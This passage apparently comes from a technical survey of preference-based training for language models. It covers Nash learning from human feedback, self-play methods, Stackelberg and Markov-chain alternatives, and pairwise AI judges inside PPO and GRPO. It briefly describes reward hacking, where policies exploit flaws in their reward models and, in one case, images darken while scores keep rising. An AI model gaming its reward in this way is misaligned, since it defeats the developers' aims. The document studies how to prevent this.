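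Nobody can compute the mixture over a language model's whole responses, so Munos and colleagues mix the two models' scores for each next token, which gives a somewhat different distribution. They also simplify the method by keeping the reference's weight constant and taking ordinary gradient steps. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that with a constant weight w, the mixture rather than the trained policy converges to a Nash policy, and the penalty for that policy is τ/(1 − w) instead of τ. For the five raters at τ = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 reduces A's final probability from 0.64 to 0.59. A weight of 1 gives the IPO policy again, with A at 0.33.

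### Self-play and other choices of opponent

Most methods of this kind differ mainly in what the policy plays against.

| Method | Opponent |
|---|---|
| IPO | Responses from a fixed μ |
| Best response | The reference policy |
| Fictitious play | An equal mixture of all past policies |
| Nash-EMA | One model whose parameters are a moving average of past ones |
| Nash-MD | A mixture of the current policy and the reference |
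| Self-play, online IPO, SPO, SPPO | The current policy |
| Extragradient methods | A trial version of the next policy |

Online IPO keeps the IPO loss but draws both responses from the current policy and compares them using a preference model. On average, its gradient points in the same direction as the self-play gradient, and it is zero exactly when the policy meets the Nash condition above. Online DPO's gradient is not generally zero at the Nash policy. With two possible responses, it is zero there only if raters are evenly split.

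SPO, introduced by Swamy and colleagues in 2024, samples several responses from the policy and rewards each one with its win rate against the others. In every round, SPPO, by Wu and colleagues, sets a target by multiplying each response's probability by exp(η × p(y ≻ π)), then fits the new policy to that target with a squared loss. Neither method's basic theory includes a penalty for moving away from the original reference policy.

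Without that penalty, self-play never settles in the three-rater cycle. If the policy answers A slightly too often, C gains, then B, then A again, and each swing is a little larger than the last. The average of all the policies can still approach one third for each answer, but a developer would have to keep the old models to use it. A penalty helps only if the steps are small enough. If the developer fully optimises the policy against the previous round's policy, with a uniform reference, each round multiplies a small deviation from one third by about 0.096/τ. At τ = 0.05, the deviation nearly doubles each round.

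Extragradient methods reduce these swings by first taking a trial step against the current policy, then returning to the starting point and taking the real step against the trial policy. EGPO, a 2025 method by Zhou and colleagues, applies this to language models and has a convergence guarantee for the latest policy.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, prove that a form of mirror descent approaches the penalised Nash policy exponentially fast, compared with a 1/T rate for Nash-MD. The speed depends on how far the preferences are from a difference of two scores. The developer must know that distance to choose the right step size, but it is hard to compute when there are many possible responses.

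### Experiments on summaries and chat

Munos and colleagues first compared a preference model with a reward model, using the same 3-billion-parameter architecture and the same 92,820 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The preference model's accuracy peaked at about 78%, only slightly above the reward model's peak of about 76%. This comparison is close to the controlled test that the studies of real raters lacked.

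They then trained smaller summarisation models with different opponents and had PaLM 2 judge 2,000 pairs of summaries for each match.

| Reference's weight in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
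| 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 (reference only) | 14.8% | 94.3% |

The best Nash-MD model beat RLHF 59.8% of the time, while pure self-play roughly tied with RLHF. Each match has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, which accounts only for the choice of summaries. The uneven results between weights of 0.125 and 0.5 suggest that training runs also vary by several points, and 59.8% is the best of several runs. Munos and colleagues say they weren't trying to show that either approach is better. The two approaches used different learned models, so a fair comparison would have to account for the quality of each model.

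The model trained only against the reference did worst, even against the reference itself, which RLHF beat 99% of the time. Munos and colleagues suspect that the model trained this way exploited flaws in the preference model that appeared against that opponent.

The online IPO paper repeated the comparison on news articles with three runs per method. Online IPO beat its RLHF baseline 79% of the time, and online DPO and Nash-MD each beat it 73% of the time. But the paper also used this baseline to choose the other methods' settings and checkpoints, which favours those methods. Comparing the newer methods with each other is more useful. Online DPO roughly tied with Nash-MD although it doesn't aim for the Nash policy, and online IPO beat Nash-MD 62% of the time although the two have similar targets. Much of the difference may therefore come from how efficiently each method uses its samples,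 since online IPO learns from both responses in each pair while Nash-MD updates on only one.

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) tested Nash-MD on general requests with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Nash-MD beat RLOO, an RLHF method, 60.7% of the time. A preference model based on HelpSteer2, the dataset also used for the training signal, scored the responses, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer Nash-MD's responses.

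### Which payoffs keep the majority's choices

The game can use payoffs other than preference probabilities. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace p(y ≻ y') with Ψ(p(y ≻ y')), as ΨPO does with a fixed opponent, and ask which functions Ψ give the solution desirable properties. They assume no ties and no KL penalty.

Their strongest property uses the Smith set, the smallest non-empty set of responses such that a majority prefers each response inside it to each response outside it. The set contains only A in the five-rater group and all three responses in the three-rater cycle. A fourth response would be outside the set if a majority preferred each of those three to it.

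| Property of the solution | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Always answers the Condorcet winner, if there is one | Ψ(q) < Ψ(1/2) when q < 1/2, and Ψ(q) ≥ Ψ(1/2) when q > 1/2 |
| Also mixes responses if there is none | The same, and Ψ(q) + Ψ(1 − q) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) |
| Never leaves the Smith set | The same, and Ψ(q) + Ψ(1 − q) = 2Ψ(1/2) |

The last two conditions also assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2. The identity function and log-odds both meet all three conditions. With a uniform μ, ΨPO with log-odds put all its probability on B in the five-rater group, because B beats C unanimously. In the game, the same payoff selects A, because the opponent gains nothing by answering C.

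The function Ψ(q) = q² meets the first two conditions but not the third. Suppose two groups of three responses each form a cycle with 90% majorities, and 55% of raters prefer any response in the top group to any response in the bottom group. With squared payoffs, the first player's solution puts 26% of its probability on the bottom group. The payoff is 0.81 for a 90% win, 0.01 for a 10% loss and 0.25 for an even match. A win and a loss average 0.41, so playing within a cycle has a higher average payoff than an even match.

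These results also apply to errors in a learned preference model, because Shi and colleagues treat the learned probability as a distorted version of the true one. If the model correctly identifies which response the majority prefers in every pair, and gives 1/2 when it compares a response with itself, its solution still picks the Condorcet winner. For the solution to stay within the Smith set, the model's probabilities for the two orders of a pair must also add up to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use, including the one in the original Nash learning paper, don't guarantee this. A developer can ensure that they do by averaging the verdicts over both orders.

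A developer might instead want the policy to match a particular distribution, such as one in which each response's probability is proportional to exp(r(y)). Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth Ψ can guarantee this. Even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly, the game with the usual payoffs gives all the probability to the response with the highest reward, because that response is the Condorcet winner. Some payoffs do produce the target distribution, but they require information that a developer rarely has, such as the number of possible responses.

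The theorem doesn't rule out a solution with a KL penalty. If Bradley-Terry holds, log-odds payoffs with τ = 1 and a uniform reference produce exactly the distribution proportional to exp(r(y)). This is the RLHF solution with the same settings, so the earlier objection to a uniform reference still applies.

### How satisfied raters are on average

Gölz and colleagues compare Nash and reward-based training by the average value raters place on the resulting policy's responses in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their model, each rater assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and prefers y to y' with probability σ(b × (value of y − value of y')). A larger b makes raters more likely to choose the response they value more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average value to the average value of the method's policy.

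For large b, the Nash policy's distortion is about b/2, and no method that relies on these comparisons can guarantee a lower one. Without a limit on KL divergence, RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about b. With a limit, their distortion can grow exponentially in b or even be unbounded, depending on which pairs raters compare. The Nash policy's bound is the same with or without the limit.

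The bound holds because the Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average value. Each unit of extra value a rater sees in the Nash policy's response raises its chance of winning by at most b/4, while each unit of lost value lowers that chance by at least about 1/2 if b is large. So to win half the time, the Nash policy's average losses can be at most about b/2 times its average gains. Those gains can't exceed its own average value, so the best policy's average value is at most about b/2 times the Nash policy's.

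The Nash policy can come close to this limit. Let b = 10, and suppose that 10% of raters value B at 1 and A at 0, while the rest value A at 0.023 and B at 0. Just over half of all choices favour A, so the Nash policy always answers A, although B is worth almost five times as much on average. RLHF without a penalty makes the same mistake. The Nash policy has a better worst case over all possible groups of raters, but it may not satisfy raters better in a typical group.

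Munos and colleagues give another argument for maximising win rates, which applies even when Bradley-Terry holds. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the model can produce the second only if it produces the first twice as often. Mixing the first two gives the highest average reward, 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third. Yet raters prefer the third response to the mixture 50.5% of the time.

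### Objections to the Nash policy

Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy does not account for how broad a response's support is. In the five-rater group it always answers A, even though B has broader support. One defense is that B's advantage comes entirely from beating C, and that adding near copies of C would not change the Nash policy. A stronger KL penalty gives some weight to breadth because it keeps some probability on C, but a developer would rarely choose τ for this reason.

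Pásztor and colleagues also object that a policy that gives different answers at random may be undesirable where users need consistency. Munos and colleagues see the mixture as a way of respecting different tastes and point out that it changes smoothly as preferences change. If the three types of rater in the cycle make up 34%, 33% and 33% of the population, unpenalised RLHF with uniform μ always answers A, while the Nash policy answers A 34%, B 32% and C 34% of the time.

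That smoothness disappears when there is a Condorcet winner. If 51% of raters prefer A to B and there are no other responses, the unpenalised Nash policy never answers B. Even when the policy mixes responses, their probabilities don't have to match the share of raters who rank each one first. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin of victory between the other two. If A, B and C are the first choices of 48%, 26% and 26% of raters, and A beats B by 48 percentage points, B beats C by 48 and C beats A by 4, the policy answers A 48% of the time, B 4% and C 48%. A developer who wants answers in proportion to first choices needs a method designed for that purpose.

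The Nash policy also depends on the accuracy of the preference model. If the model estimates p(A ≻ B) in the five-rater group at 0.49 instead of 0.6, B becomes the apparent Condorcet winner and the unpenalised policy switches entirely from A to B. With a penalty of τ = 0.1, the same error lowers A's probability from 64% to 45%. The penalty also limits how far the policy can move towards unusual responses for which the preference model is inaccurate, but it can't correct a systematic bias, such as a preference for longer responses that the model learned from its raters.

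### The Stackelberg alternative

Pásztor and colleagues let the players move in turn, as in a Stackelberg game. A leader policy gives a response, then a follower policy sees it and tries to give a better one. Without a penalty, the leader does best by choosing the response whose worst pairwise result is least bad, so it never needs to randomise. In the five-rater group, it answers A. In the three-rater cycle, every response loses to another by two to one, so all are equally good choices for the leader. If one type of rater is the most common, the leader always gives that type's favourite.

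The follower is useful when a user can reject an answer and ask for another. Suppose the user's favourite is one of the three responses in the cycle. Independent draws from the Nash policy include it with probability 56% after two tries and 70% after three. The follower answers A with C, C with B and B with A, so it doesn't repeat a response in three tries, and the probabilities rise to 67% and 100%. But any policy that never repeats a rejected answer would do just as well here, so the example doesn't show that the follower must be trained on majority preferences.

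In the Qwen experiment, the leader's answers beat Nash-MD's 50.3% of the time, and the follower's revised answers beat Nash-MD's 59.4% of the time. The follower had the advantage of a second attempt, but when Nash-MD revised its own answers, the revisions beat the originals only 49.3% of the time. This suggests that training for revision helped.

In a larger test, Pásztor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Tulu 3 project. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, the leader scored 35.0% and the follower 44.6%, compared with 33.4% for a DPO model trained from the same starting point. On a test of following precise instructions, the leader scored 71.7% and the follower 61.9%, so revision made answers more appealing but less likely to follow precise instructions.

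### The Markov chain alternative

Koriyama and Liang object that the Nash policy is pessimistic, because it prepares for the worst possible opponent when no such opponent exists. They propose repeated revision instead. Given a current response x, the next response is y with probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(U(x, y)),

where U(x, y) is larger when raters are more likely to prefer y to x. Repeating this step produces a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the one before. The share of time it spends on each response settles to fixed values, which become the target policy.

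The chain settles faster when U is closer to a sum of one score for x and one for y. In both running examples, even the best-fitting sum misses some preference probability by 1/6. With U(x, y) = p(y ≻ x)/τ and τ = 0.1, each revision is therefore guaranteed to shrink the distance from the final distribution by at least 3.6% in both.

When U is nearly a sum of scores, the Markov and Nash policies are almost the same, and both are close to an RLHF policy whose reward is the average of U against the reference. Koriyama and Liang also show that two rounds of either method then capture most of the correction for preferences that no scores can explain. The five-rater group is too far from a sum of scores for the theorem to be precise, but repeated best responses show a similar pattern at τ = 0.1. The policy favours B after the first round and answers A 70% of the time after the second, while the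 final Nash policy answers A 64% of the time.

With the same settings, the Markov chain spends 56% of its time on A, 32% on B and 12% on C. It visits C more than twice as often as the Nash policy chooses it, even though every rater prefers B to C. Two in five raters prefer B to A and the same number prefer C to A, so when the chain leaves A, it is equally likely to move to B or C.

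## Pairwise judges inside reinforcement learning

Self-play methods use estimates of how often a response beats its opponents, which an AI judge can provide by comparing pairs of responses. But reinforcement-learning algorithms such as PPO require one number for each response. Developers can get that number by having the judge compare each new response with a fixed response to the same prompt, or with others that the policy has just generated.

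### Pairwise-RL and its fixed anchor

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes Pairwise-RL, a ByteDance method that uses comparisons both to train the reward model and to reward the policy. The reward model is generative, meaning it is a language model that outputs its judgment as text. It takes a prompt, two responses and a question about which is better, and returns the probability of answering "yes". The researchers trained it on 261,760 human comparisons.

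To reduce position bias, Xu and colleagues put both orders of each training pair in the same batch. They also added a small penalty for any difference between the probability of "yes" in one order and the probability of "no" in the other.

Before reinforcement learning, the developer samples several responses to each prompt from the supervised fine-tuned model and keeps the one that an ordinary single-score reward model rates highest. This is the anchor, y*. Each training step then works as follows:

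1. The policy generates a response y.
2. The judge gives the probability that y is better than y*, then answers the reverse question with the order swapped.
3. The reward is the average of "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. If these are 0.7 and 0.6, the reward is 0.65.
4. PPO adjusts the policy to raise this reward minus the KL penalty.

PPO also needs a value model, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished response so that training can credit individual tokens. The reward depends on the anchor, which is not part of the policy's input. Xu and colleagues tried value models with and without the anchor as input, and the one with the anchor did better on five of six skills. The anchor is fixed before the policy generates anything, so in principle using it as input need not bias the updates, though they had worried that it would.

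The pairwise judge predicted human choices more accurately than a single-score model on two of three datasets (69.5% vs. 65.8% and 74.4% vs. 70.9%) and about as accurately on the third. With a 70-billion-parameter policy, pairwise PPO raised the overall score on ByteDance's internal tests from 50.9 to 52.3. It also raised scores on six of eight public benchmarks, including GPQA (from 52.1 to 55.1), but lowered the coding score on LiveCodeBench from 47.4 to 45.9.

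Xu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to less reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward model. A win probability levels off as a response's lead in score grows, so raising the lead from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. But a single-score model could supply the same bounded reward, σ(r(y) − r(y*)). The experiments did not test this, so they don't show how much of the gain came from comparing responses and how much from bounding the reward.

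The Pairwise-RL objective is the IPO objective with all of μ on one response, the anchor, so the choice of anchor can change which response gets the highest reward. In the five-rater group, B has the highest reward if the anchor is C, and A has the highest if the anchor is A or B. In the three-rater cycle, the policy learns to favor whichever response beats the anchor. With A as the anchor, τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the best policy gives C 82% of the time.

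Better anchors improved results, but only up to a point. In a smaller experiment, the overall score rose from 39.2 with a random sample as the anchor to 41.7 with the best of 30 samples, then fell to 41.2 with the best of 50. Xu and colleagues suspect the score fell because the model that picks the anchors is unreliable in its highest scores. Using the worst of five samples still gave 40.1, which is better than using a random one. They attribute this to more consistent anchor quality across prompts.

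ByteDance also used a pairwise judge of this kind in training a reasoning model. According to *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), the judge made training more stable when some tasks had verifiable rewards and others did not, possibly because it produced fewer extreme scores. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also uses a judge that compares each response with a fixed reference.

### Win rates within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in 2024, does not use a value model. The policy generates a group of responses to each prompt. Each response's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

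*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) applied this to image generation with a judge that compares every pair of images in the group. Each image's reward is its win rate, the share of the other images it beats. SPO, the self-play method from the previous section, rewards responses the same way.

Suppose a group has four responses. The judge prefers y1 to y2 and y3, y2 to y3 and y4, y3 to y4, and y4 to y1.

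| Response | Wins | Win rate | Minus the average | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 2 | 2/3 | +1/6 | +1 |
| y2 | 2 | 2/3 | +1/6 | +1 |
| y3 | 1 | 1/3 | −1/6 | −1 |
| y4 | 1 | 1/3 | −1/6 | −1 |

The responses y1, y2 and y4 form a cycle, but it cannot be detected from the rewards. If the judge reversed all three verdicts in the cycle, each response would still win once and lose once against the other two, so every reward would stay the same. Training makes y1 and y2 more likely by the same amount although y1 beat y2, and it makes y4 less likely although y4 beat y1.

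*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) proves that the expected win rate of a response y within its group is p(y ≻ π), the probability that y beats a response drawn from the current policy π. This holds because the other responses in the group are independent draws from π. The group's average win rate is always 1/2, because every comparison produces one win and one loss. Before any division by the standard deviation, the average update therefore raises the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself, which is the self-play signal of the preference game.

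Group win rates change with the policy, unlike comparisons with a fixed anchor, so they have the same convergence problems as other forms of self-play.

A single group also gives a noisy estimate of y's win rate. If y beats the policy 60% of the time, its expected advantage before division is 0.1, but its win rate in a group of eight has a standard deviation of 0.19.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

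If the four responses had a clear ranking, they would have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and their advantages after division would be 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A response with two wins would get 0.45, compared with 1 in the cyclic group. The division thus gives the same win rate more weight when the judge's verdicts contradict each other, and the average update is no longer exactly the self-play gradient.

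With single scores, the division can amplify noise. Scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 produce the same advantages as evenly spaced scores much further apart, even if the small differences are meaningless. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage and blame it for reward hacking. In one of their runs, images became unnaturally dark while the scores kept rising.

They argue that win rates avoid the problem by being more spread out, but the division rescales win rates too. If four images are equally good and the judge guesses, the final advantages still have a standard deviation of 1. Win rates can help if comparisons are more accurate than scores, or if equal steps between ranks are a better training signal than the original gaps between scores.

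Wang and colleagues tested the second possibility by converting one model's scores into win rates. This reduced the darkening but raised their benchmark result only from 63.6 to 64.3. Using a pairwise judge raised it to 69.5. That judge was a different model that also reasons before answering, so the larger gain doesn't come from the comparison format alone.

Removing the division does not always help. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research reports, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. When the judge scored each report against a rubric, GRPO reached 42.8 on a research benchmark after one pass over the data, while Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, reached 37.0. Each figure comes from a single run.

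Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also make a method less sensitive to rare disasters. Yu compared a certain reward of 0 with a gamble that pays 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The gamble wins 90% of comparisons, so win rates favour it, but it loses 1.1 on average. GRPO was trained on the actual rewards and still favoured the gamble in all 20 runs, probably because a loss of 20 makes the standard deviation large, which shrinks that loss's influence. Without the division, training on the actual rewards led to the certain 0.

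### The cost of comparing every pair

Comparing every pair among n responses takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments, or 4,950 for 100 responses. Judging each pair in both orders doubles that. Several schemes use far fewer judgments.

| Scheme | Comparisons | 8 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 4,950 |
| Seeded knockout | 2(n − 1) | 14 | 198 |
| Ring, each response against the next | n | 8 | 100 |
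| Fixed anchor from outside the group | n | 8 | 100 |
| One member of the group against the rest | n − 1 | 7 | 99 |
| Random separate pairs | n/2 | 4 | 50 |

For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used a ring of 16 responses, which reduced the number of comparisons from 120 to 16. Each response appears once in each position, so the ring also offsets position bias without extra comparisons. NVIDIA's judge also scores both responses from 1 to 5, and the reward averages a response's scores from its two comparisons. If the reward used only wins and losses, the ring y1, y2, y3, y4 from the example would give every response one win and one loss, so the group would provide no training signal. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same type of judge but returned to comparing all pairs to ensure a high-quality signal.

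*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) picks one response at random and compares it with all the others. The choice can greatly affect the ranking when verdicts form a cycle. In the example, y4 comes first if the judge compares everything with y1, but y1 comes last if the judge compares everything with y4. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) splits the group into random pairs, judges each pair in both orders and drops pairs with contradictory verdicts. Each response then has only one opponent, which makes its estimated win rate much noisier. For a response that beats the policy 60% of the time, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.49 with one opponent and 0.19 with seven.

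*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these schemes on travel planning, with groups of eight plans. In its seeded knockout, the judge first compares every plan with one the policy produced without random sampling. The results set the draw so that strong plans don't meet early, and each plan's reward depends on its final rank. Models trained with the seeded knockout won 32.5% of comparisons with a baseline, and those trained by comparing all pairs won 32.9%. An unseeded double-elimination tournament gave 30.2%, and comparing each plan only with the unsampled one gave 27.8%. With only 250 test prompts, most of these differences could be due to chance.

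Yang and colleagues ran repeated knockout tournaments with random draws and gave each report a point per win. Three knockouts among eight reports took 21 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, and cut training from 88.6 to 67.8 hours. Scoring each report separately took only 11.5 hours. The overhead is smaller when comparisons are quick and can run in parallel. For groups of 16 images, Wang and colleagues needed 7.5 times as many judge requests as with single scores, but the time spent on rewards in each training step rose only from 5 to 22 seconds.

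### Judges that learn from pairs but score single responses

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs only to train the judge. For each human comparison, the judge writes four critiques of the preferred response and four of the rejected one, each ending in a score. A critique of the preferred response earns a reward of +1 if its score exceeds the rejected response's average score by a set margin, and −1 otherwise. The rule is reversed for critiques of the rejected response. GRPO then trains the judge on these rewards.

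Song and colleagues also tried using the Bradley-Terry probability itself as the reward, but training collapsed. The judge could always increase its reward by pushing the two sets of scores further apart, much as training with the DPO loss keeps widening a gap that is already in the right direction.

Three 32-billion-parameter judges were trained on the same 21,000 comparisons. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model averaged 71.6% accuracy over two benchmarks, IRPM 77.1% and a pairwise judge 77.7%. The pairwise judge was better on one benchmark and IRPM on the other.

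IRPM judges each response once, so a group of eight takes 8 calls. RRM, a pairwise judge, compared each response with four others and needed 32. When the researchers used the judges to train a 7-billion-parameter model, IRPM raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, from 47.9% to 54.0%, a larger gain than with RRM. With four IRPM scores per response, which took about as much computation as a pairwise judge, the model reached 56.6% and also outperformed the one trained with RM-R1, another pairwise judge. IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1 but shortened reinforcement learning by 61 hours.

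This approach again uses a single score that doesn't depend on the opponent. In the three-rater cycle, C's win rate rises as the policy answers A more often, but its IRPM score would stay the same. A fixed score avoids the swings of self-play, but it doesn't push the policy toward the Nash mixture.

### When comparisons beat a scalar reward

The largest reported gains come from open-ended tasks. In a separate travel-planning test, Zhang and colleagues' knockout method won 41.8% of comparisons with the baseline, while GRPO with single scores stayed at 16.4%, the same as before reinforcement learning. But the pairwise judge also saw each plan's reasoning and use of tools, while the single scores covered only the final answer. For models that handle images as well as text, *Generative RLHF-V* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports an average improvement of 18.1% with group comparisons and 5.3%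 with standard RLHF.

Yang and colleagues' results are more mixed. After one pass over the data, comparing all pairs led the best single-score method by 46.3 to 42.8. After the second pass, GDPO, which uses separate rubric scores, had caught up, with 50.7 to 50.6. Scores for the knockout settings ranged from 46.0 to 55.1, and more repetitions did not consistently help. Each result is from one run, and the same Qwen model served as judge in training and in the final test. The best setting's score may therefore partly reflect chance or the judge's preferences.

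Yu gives the cleanest comparison with a learned reward, using simulated control tasks instead of language. One method trained directly on pairwise preferences, and the other fitted a reward model to the same preferences and then ran PPO. The scores are averages over ten runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Comparisons the reward model explains | Direct training | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
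| LunarLander | 70% | 262 | 205 |
| Acrobot | 80% | −128 | −208 |
| HalfCheetah | 99% | 1,481 | 2,371 |
| Hopper | 100% | 1,881 | 1,827 |

Yu considers the two methods comparable overall. Direct training had a significant advantage only on LunarLander, where the reward model fit the comparisons worst. The reward model fell short because it had to represent each outcome as a sum of rewards for individual steps. This result supports using comparisons directly when a reward model fits them poorly. The experiments didn't test preferences that no score can represent, because the comparisons came from true total rewards and so contained no cycles. PPO trained on the true rewards scored 4,488 on HalfCheetah, about three times as much as direct training.

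An AI judge may also be better at comparing than at scoring. Yu asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge descriptions of simulated landings. Its comparisons agreed with the true rewards 66.0% of the time, and its scores agreed 55.3% of the time, counting ties as half. The scores did worse mainly because the model gave both descriptions the same score in half of the pairs. Model size also matters. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar reward models beat generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Scalar models gained little from growing to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

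The type of error matters more than the overall error rate. Yu reversed or biased about a quarter of the LunarLander comparisons in three ways. The score fell from 262 to 258 when the errors were mostly on near ties, and to 250 when they favoured whichever outcome was presented first. It fell to 70 when errors were spread randomly across all comparisons. Position bias did little harm here because the order of presentation was unrelated to the policy's actions, so the bias averaged out.

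Near ties are still a problem when they make up almost all of the judge's comparisons. In a five-run pilot, Yu trained a lander on the verdicts of a smaller Gemini model and also required it to finish on the left half of the pad. It finished on the left in 99% of the episodes that didn't end in a crash, compared with 52% for PPO trained on a reward that ignored the requirement. But it landed in only 27% of episodes, compared with 92% when trained on error-free comparisons. Early in training almost every attempt crashed, and the judge could barely distinguish the better of two similar crashes.
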